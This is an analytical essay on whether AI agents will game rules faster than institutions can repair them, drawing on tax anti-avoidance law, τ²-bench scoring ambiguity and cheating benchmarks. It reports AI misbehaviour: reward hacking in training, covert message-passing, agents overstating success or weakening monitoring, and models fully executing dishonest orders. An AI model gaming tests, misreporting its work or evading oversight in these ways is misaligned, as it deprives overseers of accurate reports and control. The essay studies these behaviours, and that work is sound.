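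This advice is sensible, but how well it works is uncertain. The article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on purpose clauses and that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. The Sherman Act avoided a proxy partly by leaving the difficult decisions to judges. Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, and courts have spent more than a century working out which restraints are unreasonable.

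### How law responds to gaming

The Sherman Act is closer to a standard than to a precise rule. A standard, such as "drive safely", sets a goal and leaves the details to judgement. A driver cannot easily defeat its purpose while obeying its words. But drivers cannot be sure in advance what a police officer will consider safe, and two officers may disagree. A precise rule, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour, forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but everyone knows what it means and it is easy to enforce.

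Courts can instead keep the precise rule and interpret it by its purpose. In the Rio case, that might have saved the Act. But judges then have to decide what the purpose was, and a law often has several. The council might want the park to be quiet and unpolluted as well as safe, and an electric car is quiet and clean but still dangerous. People who relied on the ordinary meaning of the words may also find out too late that a court reads the law differently.

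Tax law has gone further, with doctrines aimed directly at gaming. The American one, the economic substance doctrine, denies a tax benefit unless the transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax reason for it. Courts developed the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. According to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022), the penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so the penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith.

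The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the doctrine to decide *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), a case about a mismatch in the 2017 US tax reform. Roughly, American owners owed tax on certain profits of a foreign company only if they still held the company on the last day of the tax year. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, planned a series of transactions, called Project Soy, around this rule, and the plan went through sixteen versions. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of paper earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, on 28 December 2018, Liberty Global transferred the subsidiary to its British parent. It then used the paper earnings to treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it.

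The Treasury had tried to fix the mismatch with a regulation in 2019, but a lower court found it invalid in 2022 because the Treasury had skipped public notice and comment. This shows the risk in advising regulators to amend rules quickly. The government did not dispute that the transactions complied mechanically with the tax code. But Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both parts of the economic substance test, and in April 2026 the court denied it a refund of nearly $110 million.

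The court reached this result by giving judges and officials more discretion. It treated the doctrine as relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend, which requires someone to decide what Congress intended. In August the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Allison Eid, dissenting with two colleagues from that order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), argued that the test gives too much deference to courts and the government. She preferred the approach of the US Tax Court, which decided in 2025 that judges must first establish separately whether the doctrine is relevant. The law firm Davis Polk complained in *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* that the April decision gives no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies. Tax advisers have an interest in predictable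 rules, but the complaint seems fair because two courts disagree about the threshold test.

Other countries have written general anti-avoidance rules into statute. Under section 245 of Canada's *Income Tax Act*, officials can deny the benefit of a transaction if getting it was one of the main purposes and the result misuses or abuses the Act's provisions. The section's preamble acknowledges that such a rule can make tax planning less certain, and commits to balancing a fair tax system against "taxpayers' need for certainty in planning their affairs". Undisclosed transactions carry a 25% penalty unless the taxpayer reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical arrangement.

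The British rule is narrower. Ross Martin's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) at a glance* explains that HMRC must show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A scheme survives if a reasonable person could defend it, even if officials think it unreasonable. HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* lists signs of abuse, such as contrived steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. Even so, *The GAAR* (2012), by the law firm Macfarlanes, warned that a test based on reasonableness would make normal tax planning considerably more uncertain.

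The double reasonableness test protects honest misreaders, at the price of letting some gamers through. Tests of AI agents often lack any such protection.

### When an ambiguous policy looks like an agent's error

τ²-bench scores an agent mainly by comparing the final state of the company's database with the state that a reference answer produces. The agent must also tell the customer certain facts. If the policy allows two answers and the reference contains one, an agent that chooses the other gets zero. In a study published in September 2026, Cao, a researcher at the travel technology company Amadeus, tried to find out how often this happens.

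The study covered 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times, for 1,968 runs in total. Cao first searched both policies clause by clause, with help from AI tools, for places where the text would let a competent agent justify more than one action. Cao calls these loopholes, though many offer nobody an advantage. Cao then examined failed runs to see whether the agent had relied on an unclear clause and whether a competent person could defend the same decision.

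The first stage found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. Five affected the results of seven airline tasks. None affected a retail task, because the retail software blocked the disputed actions. The airline software left more of the checking to the agent.

| Model | Success on the 7 ambiguous airline tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
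| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| All three | 37% | 51% |

One clause lets an agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 generally took this to mean that a customer who kept the booking could not have a certificate, but the reference answers gave such customers one. In one run, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights to meet the supposed condition and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. The run scored zero because the reference database contained no flight change.

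Two other tasks depend on whether a basic economy passenger, who may not change flights under the policy, may do so after upgrading. One reference answer requires this workaround and the other requires a refusal. On the task that requires a refusal, GPT-5 used the workaround in one run. In a run of the same task, Mistral-Large-3 concluded that a reservation was ineligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. Both runs scored zero, although Mistral-Large-3 clearly broke a rule and GPT-5 at most gamed one.

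The benchmark's maintainers independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for its successor, τ³-bench, including all seven that Cao identified. They reversed the expected answer on the certificates, so withholding one is now correct, but they also changed the simulated customers' instructions. They did not change the policy. In the upgrade tasks, one customer now asks for the workaround and the other refuses it, which makes both tasks passable but leaves the clause unclear. Cao suggests a one-sentence patch barring agents from proposing the workaround unless the customer explicitly requests it. That would settle these two tasks, but customers who knew about the workaround could still use it.

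The difference between 37% and 51% probably overstates the effect of ambiguity. Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run, so any task that every model always passed stayed in the comparison group. Some failures had other causes, such as the repeated tool errors that ended six of Kimi-K2-Thinking's eight runs on the two certificate tasks. Seven tasks is also a small sample. Still, the reference answers for the upgrade tasks conflict, and the maintainers' reversal on certificates is strong evidence that the clause was unclear.

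Cao's percentages imply that 305 of the 600 airline runs failed, 53 of them on the seven ambiguous tasks. The ambiguity Cao confirmed can therefore explain at most about a sixth of the failures. Most of the other failures may not be cheating either, since an agent can also fail through incompetence.

When real cheating is rare, the distortion can be much larger. Suppose agents plainly break a rule in 20 of 1,000 runs. In another 50 runs they meet an ambiguous clause, and half the time they choose the interpretation that the grader rejects. The grader then reports 45 violations, a rate of 4.5%, although the true violation rate is 2%. If the next model is equally honest but interprets the clause as the grader does, the reported rate falls to 2%.

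Scores can also hide violations. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, reuses τ²-bench's airline scoring unchanged. An AI judge records whether the agent followed the policy, but this doesn't affect the score, so an agent that breaks the policy but reaches the right final state gets full marks. Agents can also get the right score by luck. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an earlier paper by Cao and two colleagues, describes an agent that correctly refused a customer's invalid requests and offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The agent got full marks only because the conversation ended before it could make the booking. The reference answer contained only a refusal, so making the booking would have reduced the score to zero.

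A measured rate of cheating therefore means little without the wording of the rule and some check that competent people read it the same way. Researchers can avoid most of the ambiguity by explicitly forbidding a shortcut, but then they are measuring rule-breaking. To measure gaming, they have to word the rule so that it permits the shortcut, while making the rule's purpose unmistakable, for instance by stating it in the instructions.

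## The argument that AI agents will game rules better than people do

Tax lawyers read the tax code as hackers read software, looking for things it allows that its designers didn't intend. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, used this comparison to make a forecast about AI in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for the university's Belfer Center. He expected AI systems to find and exploit gaps in tax codes, financial regulations and political processes so quickly and widely that the institutions responsible for them could no longer cope. *Human Indignity* (2018) had already described a hypothetical superintelligent "super-lawyer" that finds new loopholes, but Schneier developed the idea much further, and his version doesn't require superintelligence.

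### Hacking beyond computers

Schneier defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, which is nearly the same as rule-gaming. Some flaws in rules cannot be gamed. A drafting mistake in the 2017 US tax reform gave some bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less. By contrast, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" let companies combine Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. That loophole came from the interaction of several countries' laws. Schneier expected AI to be good at finding such loopholes because a person can keep only a few rules in mind at once.

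An AI could become a hacker in two ways. Someone might tell it to find loopholes, for example by giving it the world's financial regulations and asking it to make the largest legal profit. Or an AI with an ordinary goal might find a loophole by accident. For example, a programmer trying to stop a robot vacuum from bumping into furniture trained it with a reward for not hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

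Schneier considers accidental hacking more dangerous because people might never notice it. He compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers knowingly cheated by programming cars to detect emissions tests and turn on the pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Schneier argues that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without any concept of cheating, and that nobody could discover the trick by inspecting the AI.

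But researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and this would have worked just as well if an AI had written the software. An opaque system is most dangerous where nobody can measure the outcome independently. Schneier's claim that AI has no concept of cheating is also dated. Today's language models learn from text that discusses such scandals at length, and they can explain what Volkswagen did wrong, though this doesn't show that they avoid similar shortcuts in their own work.

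Schneier is more hopeful about new rules than old ones. A legislator or a newspaper could have an AI search a bill for loopholes and publish them before the vote, but existing laws never went through such a check. In *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021), a summary of the essay, he worries about the transition period, when newly capable AI systems encounter these older laws, because no existing governance structure could handle an AI that finds hundreds of tax loopholes. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) adds that an AI might stockpile legal flaws and use them to resist the agencies that oversee it.

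### The premises

The core of Schneier's forecast fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every rule leaves gaps between its words and its purpose.
2. People leave most of these gaps unused, because searching is costly and because fear, habit and conscience restrain them.
3. Capable AI agents make searching much cheaper, and they may lack those restraints.
4. Rule-makers repair gaps more slowly than agents find them.
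5. Therefore, gaming by AI agents will outrun repair.

The claim that every rule leaves gaps is mainly conceptual, because rules are written in general terms to cover cases their drafters have not yet seen. The claims about human restraint, AI agents and how quickly gaps can be repaired are empirical, and any of them could turn out to be false.

The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits it, that agents will not run out of loopholes. Suppose agents find all hundred loopholes in a law within a week, and the legislature takes three years to close them. Gaming then outruns repair for three years and stops, unless the patches or later laws create new loopholes. Schneier thinks defence will prevail in the end, so his essay supports the conclusion only for a transition of unknown length.

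### Gaps in the words and gaps in the law

Schneier supports the first premise by citing Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. The theorem applies to certain formal systems that can express arithmetic, so for tax codes it is at most an analogy. He argues better from ordinary requests. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee doesn't have to explain that it shouldn't be a week old or snatched from a stranger. Nobody could list every such condition, and people fill the gaps with context and goodwill.

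The main objection to this premise is that judges do something similar for laws. A clever reading of a statute gains nothing if the court rejects the result, as Liberty Global found. An agent might therefore find hundreds of gaps in the wording of a law but very few that a court would let anyone use.

In 2021 Schneier also thought ambiguity would protect rules for a while, but for a different reason. He believed an AI needed precise rules, a clear objective and feedback before it could search for hacks. Financial markets might provide these, but most human systems would not. The first hockey player to curve the blade of a stick exploited a gap in the rulebook, but an AI would also have to understand aerodynamics and the players' bodies to find that hack. Schneier predicted that tax lawyers would have plenty of work for the foreseeable future.

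This protection has weakened considerably. The prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a loophole, but it relied on formal versions of legal rules, which even larger language models could not produce well enough. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched old versions of real regulations for exploits, and researchers compared the results with the patches regulators later made.

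Judicial discretion does not depend on AI's weaknesses, but it is slow and scarce, so it protects against gaming much better in large, contested cases than in small, automated ones. More than seven years passed between Liberty Global's transactions and the appeal court's ruling. A legal system can devote years to one very large refund, but not to each of ten thousand refunds of $200. No judge is present when a program checks a form or runs a test, and the program accepts whatever meets its conditions.

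### Why people leave gaps unused

Schneier writes that finding a new hack takes expertise, time, creativity and luck. People also worry about their reputations and punishment. Even sociopaths, he writes, have limited time and contradictory impulses. Corporations pursue profit more single-mindedly, but people still make corporate decisions.

The tax-avoidance industry is a counterexample. Companies already pay experts to look for loopholes worth millions, and an adviser who finds one can sell it to many clients, spreading the cost of the search among them. If people already use most of the valuable loopholes, AI agents will add less to the problem than Schneier feared.

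The premise is more convincing for gaps that are too small to interest a professional. An agent might spend a few minutes finding a trick that saves a household £50, when an accountant wouldn't spend an afternoon on it. Nobody knows how many such gaps exist, because there is no record of loopholes that people never looked for. HMRC's low estimate of tax avoidance could reflect the effective closing of loopholes as easily as a widespread choice not to use them.

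### What cheaper search changes

Whether gaming a measure raises a worker's score depends partly on how long it takes to find an exploit. Suppose a worker, human or AI, has 10 hours for a job. Each hour of honest work earns 1 point on the measure and 1 on the goal. Each hour of using an exploit earns 3 points on the measure and 0 on the goal, but the worker must first spend s hours finding it. Honest work earns 10 points on the measure and gaming earns 3(10 − s), so gaming scores higher only if the exploit takes less than about 6.7 hours to find.

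A person who needs 8 hours to find the exploit would earn only 6 points by gaming, so they stay honest. An agent that needs 0.1 hours would earn 29.7. If the agent only maximises its score, the measure almost triples and the goal falls from 10 to 0. Since the rule and the exploit are the same in both cases, the rule worked for people only because the exploit was hard for them to find.

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a search will succeed, and an inspector may catch the gaming. Cheap search changes both calculations.

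| Hours of search | Points from gaming | Chance of success needed to justify the search | Chance of detection needed to deter gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | Never worthwhile | None needed |
| 6 | 12 | 75% | 17% |
| 3 | 21 | 21% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 0.5% | 66% |

The success column assumes that a worker whose search fails spends the remaining hours on honest work. The detection column assumes that the worker is sure to find the exploit, and that an inspector who detects it cancels all the points but adds no fine. A person who needs six hours to find the exploit should search only if fairly confident of success, but the agent should search even if it expects to succeed only once in 200 attempts. Inspections that catch one gamer in five are enough to deter that person but not the agent.

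The same calculation can include restraints. If conscience makes gaming feel like a loss of 14 points, a person will game only if the search takes less than 2 hours. The agent would still game with the same restraint because its search takes only 0.1 hours, and only a restraint worth at least 19.7 points would stop it. As searching gets faster, an agent therefore needs stronger restraints than people do to behave equally well. But an agent that absolutely refuses to game is safe however fast it searches, so fast search alone does not establish the third premise.

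The calculation also depends on how much time the agent gets. Suppose it does everything 80 times faster than the person, so that an 8-hour search takes 0.1 hours. If its employer also gives it 80 times less time, the search still takes 80% of the time available and honest work is still the better choice. For gaming to become the better choice, the search has to take a smaller share of the available time, and that may not happen everywhere. Search is likely to take the least time for programming exploits, because a test either passes or fails. An agent may not know whether a legal exploit works until a court rules on it years later.

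### Training agents to follow intent

Developers might train agents to respect what people mean, which would give them the restraint that, on this argument, they lack. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the market would also weed out agents that take instructions too literally. They imagine asking a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

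This is convincing for failures that people can see. But an agent that games only what its testers cannot observe would pass every trial, as Volkswagen's cars did for years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on training to solve the problem. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, is their joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect.

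An agent trained perfectly to follow its user's intent would still game rules when the user asked it to. To stop that, developers would have to train the agent to put the legislature's purpose above the user's wishes, and many customers would then prefer a competitor's product. Refusing suspicious requests would not work well either. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Similarly, a person who asks an agent to find the weak points in a bill may be planning to exploit them, or may have drafted the bill and want to fix them.

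### Exploits that need more than an idea

Many exploits also require money, legal standing or accomplices. Liberty Global's plan needed a Belgian subsidiary and billions of dollars, so an ordinary taxpayer could not have carried out the same plan even if an agent had invented it. In the numerical example, if the exploit takes 7 hours to set up, gaming earns at most 9 points, less than honest work, even when finding the exploit takes no time.

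This objection holds for most people and many ambitious schemes, but those who already have the money and companies such schemes require can use agents too. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), a report of a talk by Schneier, records his prediction that investment bankers, rather than the public, would find the hacks in the tax code. For the same reason, he expects AI hacking to reinforce existing power.

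Other exploits require little more than paperwork. DoNotPay, an automated service, has helped people overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York. Contesting a ticket is legitimate, but the service shows how automation can make a rarely used option common. In an experiment that Schneier describes, researchers used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Officials accepted the comments as real people's views until the researchers asked for their removal. A programming agent needs even less, because it usually already has access to the code and the tests.

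### Finding a gap and closing it

The most serious objection to the premise that repair is slow is that rule-makers can use AI to search for gaps too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

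Laws differ from software in ways that make this history less reassuring. Statutes are public, so a tax authority cannot study them before its opponents do, although it does see tax returns, which may reveal that people have started using a loophole. A software company usually wants to fix a flaw it finds and can do so alone, whereas a legislature needs a majority to close a loophole, and some of its members may like it. Publishing a list of loopholes will not close the ones that lobbyists got into the tax code for their clients. Schneier notes that lobbyists constantly try to insert such provisions, sometimes with the sponsoring legislator's knowledge.

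A body with the authority to fix a rule on its own can do so quickly. The 2017 US tax reform capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bills early. Before the end of 2017, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, ruled that in most cases this would not work. It was interpreting the law, so it didn't need Congress to change it. A company can close a gap in its own refund policy even faster.

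Statutes are harder to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have weakened the US government's ability to act. *Prepare for AI Hackers*, a profile of Schneier in Harvard Magazine, reports his view that human systems will need ways to close loopholes as fast as AI finds them. It also notes that hacks can drive progress, so rule-makers need not close every gap. The premise therefore looks strong for harmful loopholes in national legislation, but much weaker for company policies and for rules that an agency can reinterpret alone.

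### The "normal technology" objection

*AI as Normal Technology* challenges the idea of a sudden wave of gaming. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread over decades too, even if models improve quickly, because companies must first turn the models into useful products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

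Methods for making important decisions change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If this pattern continues, agents will get few chances to game important rules at first, and institutions will have time to respond. Regulators responded to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, by introducing new curbs such as circuit breakers.

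They also discuss gaming directly, using the example of a well-known game-playing agent that learned to steer its boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They think agents trained to maximise a single score in this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. This is reasonable when the failure is as obvious as an unfinished race, but less reassuring when the agent produces something that looks finished, such as a compliance report that satisfies the auditor.

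The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will set the speed of adoption. The paper cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. These figures do not show that organisations trust AI with important decisions, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. But a few aggressive users can do a great deal of gaming, so average adoption is a poor guide to how much gaming there will be.

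Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the reply mostly did not address their arguments. They said their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one set without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did roughly that in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreeing with them about the labour market but not about the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

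Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against someone who privately asks an agent for a loophole. It offers more protection against agents that game rules unasked, because they can do so only where they have been put to work. A cautious hospital may not use agents for years, whereas software companies already use them routinely.

The two camps also agree on when the objection would fail. Their joint statement says that AI would stop being a normal technology if "strong AGI" (systems that can do virtually everything as well as top humans) arrived within the next decade. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, where AI automates AI research.

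By November, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani were putting more emphasis on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they write that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reforms, and that human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do. That limit also applies to the people who repair rules. If a tax authority takes ten years to adopt AI and its most aggressive taxpayers take one, those taxpayers have a nine-year advantage.

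## What it would mean for governance to be inadequate, and how to test it

A tax authority that adopts AI nine years after its most aggressive taxpayers may lose a lot of revenue in the meantime. Its failure would not show that tax authorities in general cannot cope with AI agents, because it might only have needed a bigger budget or quicker managers. The inadequacy claim can mean at least three things:

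- Present capacity: existing rules fail with today's staff, budgets and procedures.
- Full effort: the rules would fail even if the institutions had more money, more staff and AI tools of their own.
- Human traits: this kind of institution fails because it relies on things agents may lack, such as fear of punishment, concern for reputation and conscience.

A growing backlog of loopholes is evidence that rule-makers can't keep up with their current staff and tools. To test whether they would still fail at full effort, they would need to be given more of both to see whether the backlog shrinks. Showing that governance fails because it relies on human traits that agents lack requires comparing agents with people, since a fine that fails to deter an agent might not have deterred a person either.

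One reading can be true while another is false. Agents could lack every human restraint and still do little harm if inspectors catch them and rule-makers close gaps quickly. Agents as scrupulous as people could still overwhelm a small office if there were enough of them. All three readings also depend on how much gaming is tolerable, and someone has to set that limit before looking at the results. A natural choice is the amount of gaming that people already do. For British tax, HMRC's estimate of £0.7 billion lost to avoidance gives a rough starting figure, but many rules have no such estimate.

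### How many loopholes stay open

A simple model shows why faster discovery could overwhelm rule-makers. As long as repairs keep pace with discoveries, the number of known loopholes open at any time equals the discovery rate multiplied by the average repair time. If people find four loopholes a year in a tax code and each takes three years to close, 12 are open at any time. If agents find 400 a year and repairs still take three years, the number open settles at 1,200. To get back to 12, the legislature would have to close each loophole in about 11 days.

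Few legislatures could do that, but the calculation again assumes that loopholes never run out. Suppose instead that the code contains 600. People would take 150 years to find them all, and agents would take 18 months. For a while all 600 would be open at once, but the last would close after four and a half years, leaving a much better tax code. Each loophole stays open for three years in either case, so the agents would concentrate the damage in a shorter period without adding to the total exposure of 1,800 loophole-years.

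Slow discovery does have one advantage, because laws may not last 150 years. If the legislature replaces the code after 20 years, people will have found only 80 of its loopholes and will never have used the rest.

Legislatures also keep creating loopholes. If new laws add 20 a year, the number open eventually settles at 60, even if agents find each one immediately. That is five times the human figure but far below 1,200. If every two patches open one new loophole, the original 600 grow to 1,200 in total. If every patch opens at least one, agents never run out of loopholes to find.

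The model's most doubtful assumption is that a legislature can work on hundreds of repairs at once. If it can finish only four a year, clearing 600 loopholes takes about 150 years, and the exposure rises from 1,800 loophole-years to roughly 45,000. A test of the claim should therefore measure how many repairs an institution can complete in a year, as well as how long each one takes.

Repair time also includes the time before anyone notices the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system during training for more than two months. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed. It patched the flaws, but within days the models had found a new way to pass messages through the same system. Measuring repair time only from the crash to the patch would have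 made the repair look fast and successful.

### Six tests

| Test | Result that would support the claim | Result that would refute it | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and agents under the same rules and incentives | Agents game much more often, or do more damage when they do | Agents game no more than people | Human traits |
| Gaming without instruction | Agents exploit gaps during ordinary tasks | Agents leave gaps alone or report them | Human traits |
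| Trend with capability | More capable agents game more, despite training against it | Gaming stays flat or falls, even on hard tasks | Human traits, and how long any present success will last |
| Response to sanctions | Penalties that restrain people don't restrain agents | Agents respond at least as strongly as people | Human traits |
| Repair time | Open loopholes pile up | The number open stays steady or falls | Present capacity, or full effort if rule-makers have AI tools |
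| Harm in the field | Losses pass the agreed limit where agents are common | Losses stay within the limit there | Present capacity, or full effort if enforcement has grown too |

Each refuting result counts only against the reading beside it, so the repair problem would remain even if agents never gamed rules unasked.

A more capable agent may cheat more simply because it finds more opportunities, so a rise in cheating with capability does not by itself show a greater willingness to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated willingness from opportunity by planting clues to forbidden material and recording which agents found them. Two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than three newer ones and also cheated less often after finding one, which suggests that willingness had grown along with ability. Other comparisons gave different results, and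 Rogero describes the overall evidence as mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, found no significant overall trend over time. It also raised the possibility that reward hacking moves to harder tasks as models improve, which a fixed set of easy tasks would miss.

Tests of sanctions need to vary the size of a penalty separately from its likelihood. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gives agents a purchasing job under fines of $2,400, $4,800 or $7,200, which it describes as "unlikely but possible", "possible" and "likely". The larger fines are also more likely, so a change in behaviour across these levels could come from either size or likelihood. Total crime counts can also mislead. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a simulated society had more crime with deterrence than without it, but a single agent instructed to stir up conflict committed most of the crimes,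 and crime among the other agents fell.

Measuring harm in the field starts with a rate of misconduct. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. It classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. To show that governance is failing, researchers would also need to know how often human programmers do the same, how much harm the incidents caused, and how many were caught in time.

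### People and agents under the same rule

No published study appears to have given people and AI agents the same weak rule and the same reward, then counted how often each gamed the rule without being asked. The closest is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which compared how people and language models respond to a request to cheat.

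In their first game, participants earned one cent per point reported across ten die rolls. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the rolls on their behalf. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, without revealing whether the writer had a person or a machine in mind. According to the journal version, the human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so an honest agent earned less when the writer wanted to cheat.

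When the writer wanted a six reported every time, people complied in about 40% of cases. A follow-up tested four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in 79%.

The second game was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Some writers told their agents to declare nothing.

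| Response to a request to declare nothing | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

People and models were equally likely to refuse outright, but most of the people who cheated still declared something, while the models that cheated nearly always declared nothing. When asked to be honest, about 11% of people and about 5% of models under-declared, although some of those people may just have made mistakes.

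This is good evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 carried out dishonest orders more completely than people did. It is much weaker evidence about rule-gaming, because a false report breaks the rules and the idea of cheating came from the person giving the orders. The incentives also did not really match, since people worked for a bonus, whereas GPT-4 only read about the writer's payoff.

An earlier part of the study suggests that agents could increase cheating without being less honest than people. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. Other participants, with the same die rolls and payments, had to delegate the reports to a simple program by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people did not have to spell out a lie.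 A matched test should therefore include people who work through agents, as well as people and agents working alone.

Other research shows that closer matching is feasible. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips for real money in groups of three, and language-model agents then played the same games with the same starting chips. But the experiment tested bargaining, and the players had no rule to game. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) is more suitable because it uses ambiguous requests that a model can misread to its own advantage. It builds on research into how children use loopholes, so similar requests could probably work with adults too.

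Even under the same rules, people and agents may face different conditions. *The AI Economist* (2020) tested tax schedules on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on paid participants in the same simulated economy. The people played less well and reacted more slowly, so the researchers had to divide the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three for people to reach the higher ones. Anyone comparing how people and agents game rules will similarly have to choose between giving both equal time and giving both enough time to do equal work. As the earlier ten-hour job example showed, that choice alone can determine whether gaming is worthwhile.

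### Why laboratory cheating rates cannot stand in

Laboratory studies of agents alone are much more common, and some report high rates of cheating. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 model versions the same 60 programming assignments and recorded cheating in 64% of 2,640 attempts. The gap between this rate and the 5% of people who misreported their own die rolls does not show that agents are far less honest, because the researchers designed each assignment so that one of its five tests contradicted the written specification. The instructions said that the task was accepted only if every test passed, but no honest solution could pass all five. Ozer and colleagues also warn against comparing their figure with rates of human offending.

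Nobody knows what human programmers would have done with those assignments. Some might well have written a special case to satisfy the faulty test and told the client about it. The agents often did something similar. By the researchers' corrected estimate, about half of the reports from cheating attempts mentioned the conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an earlier study with the same kind of task, included a version with one extra sentence telling the agent that the specification takes priority and that it should leave the faulty test failing. That sentence makes the expected behaviour much clearer, and a comparison with people would need equally clear instructions.

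Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 77% of attempts on the contradictory tests that Ozer and colleagues used. Neither figure is the model's true rate of cheating, because no single rate holds across all tasks.

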